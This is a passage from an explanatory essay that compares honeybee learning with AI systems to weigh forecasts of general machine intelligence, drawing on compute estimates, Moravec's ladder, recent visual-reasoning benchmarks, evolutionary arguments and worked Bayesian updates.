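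The bees also needed only four training pictures, far fewer than the program, though they saw each one many times. They had practised only matching identical pictures, whereas the program had practised what the test required, sorting new pictures into categories. This impressed guicost more than the bees' scores did. But if the bees simply chose the most similar picture, they needed only a good sense of which pictures look alike to pass the test, and they probably had that before training.

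The computation and energy the machine needs also keep falling. Wibowo and colleagues replaced the ResNet-12 with a smaller network that needs 149 million multiply-and-add steps instead of 525 million. On a related test, in which a program has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, its average accuracy was 66.5 per cent, compared with 68.6 for the larger network. The smaller network runs on a chip that uses about a twentieth of a watt. A comparison with bees therefore depends on which year's machines it uses.

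### From a ratio to a date

guicost put the ratio of 1,000 into Cotra's model to see what it would do to the forecast. Carlsmith's range for the human brain was 10 trillion to 100 quadrillion FLOP/s. Dividing by 1,000 gives 10 billion to 100 trillion FLOP/s for transformative AI, well below Cotra's central estimate of 10 quadrillion. The model's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035.

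The study advised a much smaller change, to 2045, because so many of its figures were uncertain. Shah also guessed 2045, using his ratio of 20. With the higher figure for the program and some allowance for everything else a bee does, there was little reason to move the date, and the result would have supported Cotra's original assumption that brains and machines need similar amounts of computation.

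Even 2035 is later than many forecasters now expect. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that by 2022 Cotra had already moved her own forecast to 2040. It attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 per cent. Including extra hardware, effective training computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model, it gave 2030.

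Some forecasts are earlier still. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Until then, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who have brought their dates forward, as well as many sceptics.

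These forecasts concern different events from Cotra's, so the dates aren't directly comparable. They also don't show that the bee ratio was right, because they rely on measured progress in AI and not on brains. The ratio matters less when progress is this fast. A thousandfold difference in training computation takes more than five years to make up at 3.6 times a year, but less than three at 10.7 times a year.

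### Measuring language models in bees

People also compare brains and machines by size. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers it learns in training, and they work a little like synapses. A joking proposal on the forum LessWrong defined one "beepower" as a billion parameters, on the grounds that a bee has about a billion synapses. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, or 175 beepower, which is roughly the size of a hedgehog's brain by this measure. The ResNet-12 has 12.9 million, just over 1 per cent of one beepower.

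The joke's author estimated the billion synapses by multiplying an estimated 140,000 or so neurons in the mushroom bodies by 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure from human brains. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, say that nobody knows how many synapses a bee's brain has, but they infer from the fruit fly's wiring diagram that it has fewer than half a billion. By their figure, GPT-3 would equal more than 350 bees.

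Halving the number of synapses makes little difference to the earlier estimate of computation, because neurons account for most of it. But it doubles every ratio of parameters to synapses.

It is also unclear whether one parameter should count as one synapse. The argument for counting them equally is that they store similar amounts of information. Researchers can recover about five bits from the strength of a synapse, and a parameter works almost as well when compressed to eight bits or even four. But this comparison leaves out how often each one is used and how long the system has trained. Nor can we infer from the number of connections that GPT-3 can write an essay or that a bee can find her way home from a distant field.

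### Could a machine do everything a bee does?

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire thought that matching everything a bee does was a better goal than matching it on any single task. In *Bee-level intelligence* (2017), he noted that bees fly, avoid obstacles, find flowers, come back, tell other bees where the flowers are, and fight off invaders. He knew of no software with this kind of intelligence, yet he suspected that most computers already had far more computing power than a bee's brain and, if so, a lack of computing power would not explain the gap.

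Marshall and Barron compare bees with robots controlled by transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and think the robots lack specialised structure. A transformer starts out with much the same structure throughout and learns nearly everything from data, whereas a bee's brain has separate parts that evolved for particular jobs. For instance, one part detects the pattern of polarised light around the sun and passes it to another that tracks which way the bee is facing. These parts use regularities in the world, such as how the sky's pattern depends on the sun's position, so the bee doesn't have to learn them from experience.

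A bee can fly without practice, and she can navigate well after about twenty minutes of flying around the hive. That figure leaves out what evolution had already done. Marshall and Barron describe animal brains as having been "massively 'pre-trained' on a planetary scale". It would be fairer to compare the twenty minutes with the extra training that an already trained network needs before it can control a new robot. The transformers that Marshall and Barron describe have between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Even the small ones need a powerful processor on board the robot, and the large ones usually run in a data centre.

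They also argue that transformers don't reason and only match inputs to likely outputs. This is hard to reconcile with Lifland and colleagues' description of AI that now speeds up AI research. The argument about energy and computing needs is stronger, because a small flying robot has to carry its own battery and processor. It can't use a method that needs a data centre unless it has a reliable connection to one.

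The 2023 study of decision times included a model that might suit such a robot. In the model, one unit gathers evidence for accepting a flower and another gathers evidence for rejecting it. As one unit gets closer to a decision, it suppresses the evidence in the other, and what the bee has learned about a colour biases the outcome. When MaBouDi and colleagues removed either the learning or the competition between the units, the model no longer behaved like the bees.

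Marshall also co-founded Opteran, which puts software modelled on bee brains onto specialised chips. According to *Why honeybees may be the key to better robots and drones* (Kahn, 2022), Opteran had tried its system on drones, mining robots and a dog-like robot. Its chief executive said that ordinary navigation software needs 5 to 250 megabytes of memory per square metre mapped, while Opteran's could navigate about as well with 1 kilobyte in total. Marshall said that a version for recognising handwritten digits was right more than 70 per cent of the time after seeing one example of each.

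These are a company's claims about its own product, and Marshall's stake in it is a reason for some caution about his criticism of transformers. The claims also concern separate skills, and neither Kahn nor Marshall and Barron describe a robot that does everything on Lemire's list.

Copying a whole insect brain into a computer would be a more direct route. A commenter on the bee study cited Logan Thrasher Collins's estimate that scientists might be able to emulate a fruit fly's brain almost perfectly in about 20 years. Scientists have since finished the fly's wiring diagrams, which were a large part of the work, but an emulation also needs to reproduce how each neuron responds to its inputs and how connections change as the fly learns.

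The same commenter suggested testing how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by combining existing programs in a bee-like drone. To match a bee, the drone would need to learn its surroundings in about twenty minutes of flight, find flowers it had never seen, remember which ones were worth visiting and return from several kilometres away, all without outside help. Engineers could then measure the computation needed for the whole set of tasks, without guessing what share of its brain a bee uses to look at pictures.

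## What can insect abilities tell us about how close general machine intelligence is?

A drone that could do everything a bee does would still be far from matching a person. AI researchers have long argued about whether engineers could get from one to the other by steady improvement, and the roboticist Hans Moravec was the best-known optimist. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the time to the simpler invertebrates. He expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful in the next ten years, which would make reptile-like machines possible.

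### A ladder from insects to people

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives the numbers behind this forecast. A human retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

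Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. A top gaming graphics card now does around 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is about the same, so his hardware forecast was good.

He also described what robots would do on the way up. These are the stages in Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000):

| Stage | Computing power | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
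| Insect | 10 MIPS | Follow a set route using a few chosen landmarks |
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Carry out almost any simple chore that someone has programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learn from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse actions in a simulation and learn by imitation |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | Reason abstractly and generalise |

Moravec thought this route needed no great theories, because animal intelligence had also evolved in small steps. He calculated that large computers were gaining capacity about ten million times faster than the largest nervous systems had. To compare them, he matched bits of computer memory to neurons in a way he admitted was arbitrary. His comparison therefore shows how fast computer capacity was growing, but not what level it had reached relative to nervous systems.

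The bee experiments show that Moravec put the lower stages in the wrong place. Bees learn from reward and punishment, in the form of sugar and quinine, which he put at the mouse stage. They also learn partly by watching one another, which he put at the monkey stage. He thought insect nervous systems were hardwired from birth. He estimated each neuron at 1,000 instructions per second, so a honeybee's brain, with just under a million neurons, comes to just under 1,000 MIPS, less than a hundredth of what he allowed for the mouse.

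If his conversion is roughly right, learning by trial and error needs much less computing power than he thought. This should encourage anyone who hopes to build general intelligence with limited computing power. But it also means that computers have had enough power to do what a bee does since about 2000, when Moravec's robots ran at 1,000 MIPS. That fits Lemire's suspicion that something other than computing power keeps machines from matching bees.

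Moravec still had a good reason to start with insects. He had noticed that computers easily reach adult level on intelligence tests and at draughts, but struggle to perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), quotes his explanation that animals have been evolving their senses and movements for a billion years, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. If he was right, a machine that could see and move like an animal would have most of what it needs to think like a person.

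### The monkey in the tree

Mitchell doubts that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuous scale. She writes that when a machine does something amazing in one area, people often assume the whole field is closer to general AI. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was "making progress towards landing on the moon".

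The joke is slightly unfair, because descendants of tree-climbing primates did land on the Moon, and their grasping hands probably helped. A first step can be real progress, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the distance left, just as nobody could have predicted the date of the Moon landing from the height of the tree.

Computer face recognition shows how this can happen. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace program could judge whether two photographs showed the same person about 97 per cent of the time, about as well as people did on the same test. Later face recognition programs were more accurate, but they still couldn't hold a conversation or plan a journey. A machine can therefore match people at recognising faces without having general intelligence.

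Some supposed first steps towards general AI do lead to more general systems, however. Mitchell's examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue led to better chess programs, but companies built today's general-purpose models largely by extending the method behind GPT-3.

A clue at the time was that Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple sums without separate training for each. GPT-3 did many of these things badly, and anyone judging the two systems by their best performance would have found Deep Blue more impressive. This is only one comparison, made with hindsight, but it suggests paying more attention to how many unrelated things a system can do than to how well it does one of them.

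Mitchell also warns that researchers often name a test after the skill they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension. Programs have beaten people on such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts, without having the skill. Bee research has the same problem with words like "counting" and "zero". If the researchers who trained honeybees on cards of shapes had reported only that bees can choose the picture with more edge, few people would have seen a lesson about general intelligence.

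### Good at theorems, worse at coffee mugs

On Moravec's ladder, abstract reasoning comes last. But general-purpose models now reason about some very hard problems while still making mistakes about what is in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, among AI's recent achievements, and then test 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them (the answer is four).

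The exam has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. But they answered all four variants in a group correctly, four times each, in an average of only 86 per cent of the groups.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers across all 18 models, and miscounting objects alone accounted for 23 per cent. Questions with pictures made up 58 per cent of the exam, so the models got them wrong at least about twice as often as the other questions. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being out by one.

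When Kelly and colleagues allowed longer reasoning, the models' consistency rose by an average of only 1.9 percentage points on counting questions, compared with 28.5 points on questions about following strict instructions.

The best models scored higher overall than people working alone with pen and paper, who got 91 per cent of the original questions right. The two groups differed more by subject. People did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and algorithms, and the models did the reverse. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam shows where models are weak, not how often they make mistakes in everyday use.

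A model's score can depend heavily on which questions are chosen. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, and removed those that were already easy for models. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 per cent of the questions within three tries, but only 27.5 per cent of the counting questions. The same model scored 96.8 per cent on *Humanity's First Exam* with a single try.

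In one of the harder counting questions, the models had to count the rings that were the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer was 106, and their answers ranged from 16 to 171. Bees have only been tested with a handful of shapes, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 27.5 per cent doesn't mean that a bee can count better than it can.

Models do better at judging whether things are the same. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave them a harder version of the matching task that bees have learned. A model saw two pictures with the same made-up name, each showing three objects in the same pattern, such as small, large, small. It then chose which of two new pictures should have that name. One had the same pattern but new objects, and the other had the old objects but a different pattern.

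GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. Two smaller models chose it only 32 and 43 per cent of the time, but reached 83 and 100 per cent when the researchers asked them to think step by step. Matching by number was harder, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 82.5 per cent when the pictures had only equality of number in common.

Minegishi and colleagues also found components in some openly available models that pushed the models towards the matching pattern. Switching these off hurt performance on a separate set of abstract puzzles more than switching off random components did. This is direct evidence that one mechanism helps with more than one kind of task, and nobody has comparable evidence for how bees learn "same".

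Moravec's 1998 account of machine progress fits these results better than the idea that machines must first master what insects do and only later reason like people. He imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, was already under water. Chess and theorem-proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks. The flood has since covered much of the foothills, as he expected. He was less successful with social interaction, since computers could hold a good conversation before they could reliably count coffee mugs.

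A machine's performance on bee-like tasks is therefore a poor guide to how general it is. DeepFace was very good at one of these tasks, recognising faces, but could do nothing else. Models that can do many different tasks still make mistakes on easy pictures.

### Would intelligence evolve again?

Another argument starts from the fact that bees, like humans, evolved. Evolution produced human intelligence without planning ahead, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both made similar arguments. This reasoning assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

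Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that an observation selection effect makes our own existence poor evidence for that assumption. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets. They would find that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded nearly everywhere.

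Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so learning that you are in one of these rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more people. Tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads before you know your room number, and learning it makes the odds even.

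If the Self-Indication Assumption is right, the evolutionary argument is strong, because far more observers like us would exist if intelligence evolved easily. But the assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that hardly any evidence could outweigh it, which Shulman and Bostrom say some people may find objectionable. Without the assumption, we have to look for intelligence that evolved outside our own line of ancestors, because nothing guarantees that we would find any there.

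Shulman and Bostrom's examples are octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. It was also the last common ancestor of people and bees, so the same reasoning applies to bees, though Shulman and Bostrom don't discuss bee intelligence.

Suppose complex learning was a fluke, and each lineage starting from that worm had one chance in a thousand of evolving it. We would find it in our own ancestors anyway, but it would be very surprising to find it in another lineage that we had picked in advance. Scientists write about bees because they turned out to be clever, though, not because anyone picked them in advance. If there were thirty lineages to search besides our own, the chance that at least one had evolved complex learning would be about 3 per cent.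 That is still low enough to count heavily against a fluke, and clever octopuses make a fluke even less likely.

This reasoning only works up to the level that the other lineages reached. Bees are evidence that learning from experience, and perhaps learning simple rules, isn't very hard to evolve, but not that the remaining steps to human intelligence are easy. As far as we know, human-level intelligence has appeared only once on Earth. That might be because it is hard to evolve, or because the first species to reach it prevents others from following by taking over the planet and driving its rivals extinct.

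Even up to the bee's level, there are two reasons for caution. First, a bee's brain, like a chess program, may work in a way that can't be extended to other kinds of problem. Second, separate lineages still inherited a lot from their common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the ancestor already had. Nervous systems evolved only once, so the unlikely step might have been the neuron itself. This second concern matters less for AI than it did in 2012, because networks of very simple artificial neurons have since learned many tasks.

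No insect is anywhere near as intelligent as a person, although about 10¹⁹ insects are alive, by an estimate that Shulman and Bostrom use, and they have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve. This may be only weak evidence that going beyond insect intelligence is hard, because an insect may gain little from a better brain. Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal that lives for a few weeks has little time to benefit from what it learns.

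For the steps above the level of bees and crows, Shulman and Bostrom look at timing. Suppose a burglar has an hour to pick several locks, some of which would normally take days or years, and we hear about him only if he succeeds. In the rare cases when he does, each hard lock will have taken about the same time on average, however hard it was, and about as much time will be left at the end.

Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years. If very unlikely evolutionary steps are usually about that far apart, there were probably fewer than eight in the whole history of life, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is some evidence that the last stage of our evolution did not require a long series of very unlikely steps, although it assumes that evolution worked somewhat like the burglar.

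Even if intelligence was easy for evolution, it might not arrive soon in machines. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of brains. They allowed for 10²⁴ neurons in the world's insects and 10²⁵ in all animals. With a very simple model of a neuron, which needs 1,000 FLOP/s, replaying a billion years in one year would take 10³⁷ FLOP/s. Their full range was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, while the fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10¹⁶. Today's general-purpose models needed far less computing power because they learned from human writing instead of repeating evolution. The time evolution took therefore helps little in predicting when engineers will succeed.

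### How much should a clever bee change your mind?

Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing a belief in light of evidence. The change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with if it were false. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that general AI is near. You then learn that a machine has matched people at one narrow task. You would have expected this with probability 0.6 if general AI were near and 0.5 if it were far off, since narrow successes are common either way. The new probability is

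(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 = 34%

Now suppose instead that you learn that one system can master many unrelated tasks. You would have expected this with probability 0.8 if general AI were near but only 0.2 if it were far off. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

Weak evidence can add up. Five findings like the first would raise 30 per cent to 52 per cent if they were independent. Lists of impressive bee experiments can mislead because the findings may not be independent. If bees learn faces, patterns and colours in much the same way, learning about one of these abilities makes the others less surprising, so each of the others adds less evidence.

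For bees, we can first ask whether each result is evidence that they have general intelligence. A result is weak evidence if we would expect it almost as often from a collection of narrow skills.

| Result | Strength as evidence of generality | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling faces apart | Weak | Ordinary pattern learning is enough |
| Choosing by number | Weak | Bees can often succeed by following edges |
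| Matching colours after training on smells | Moderate | The rule carried over to another sense |
| Pulling strings | Weak | Bees repeat whatever brings the flower closer |
| Moving a ball under a flower | Moderate | Bees combined separate lessons, but had earned sugar by moving the ball |
| Related scores on three learning tasks | Weak | The tasks were few and similar |
| One bee learning many unrelated tasks | Strong | Nobody has done this experiment |

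Someone who thinks general intelligence is easy to achieve can accept most of this table. Their best argument is that bees can learn tasks they did not evolve to do. Honeybees learned to recognise human faces and to match smells and then colours, apparently with brains that evolved for finding flowers. Language models make it easier to believe that such learning could go much further. With one fairly simple training method and a lot of computing power, they acquired many skills that nobody had programmed separately. Perhaps a much larger bee brain would also acquire many new skills.

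Someone who thinks the experiments show only narrow competence can reply that researchers choose tasks they think a bee might manage, and that successes are more likely than failures to become famous. Nearly all the tasks involve choosing or moving something to get sugar, and learning one seems to help a bee little with the next. Models with a handful of neurons can do some of these tasks, and DeepFace matched people at a demanding task without any general ability. Nobody knows whether a larger bee brain would learn more kinds of thing or just remember more flowers.

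A very strong result from bees would matter for this disagreement, but it would affect AI forecasts less. It would first have to change your view of how much machinery general intelligence needs, and that would then have to change your view of when AI will achieve it.

Suppose you think there is a one-in-three chance that general intelligence needs little machinery. You put the chance that general AI is near at 40 per cent if it does and 25 per cent if it doesn't, which gives 30 per cent overall. Then someone shows that a single bee can learn many unrelated tasks, a result you think is four times as likely if general intelligence needs little machinery than if it needs a lot. Your one-in-three chance rises to two in three, but the chance that general AI is near rises only from 30 to 35 per cent.

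The effect is larger if you think a lack of computing power is the main obstacle. You might then give general AI a 70 per cent chance of being near if it needs little machinery, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The overall chance is again 30 per cent, but the same evidence from bees would raise it to 50 per cent.

The smaller change is more reasonable because, by Moravec's estimate, computers passed a bee's computing power long ago, and that alone did not give them general intelligence. An increase from 30 to 63 per cent would require evidence of a machine, rather than an insect, learning many unrelated tasks. Models that can prove theorems, write programs and answer questions about pictures already provide such evidence, even if they sometimes miscount objects.
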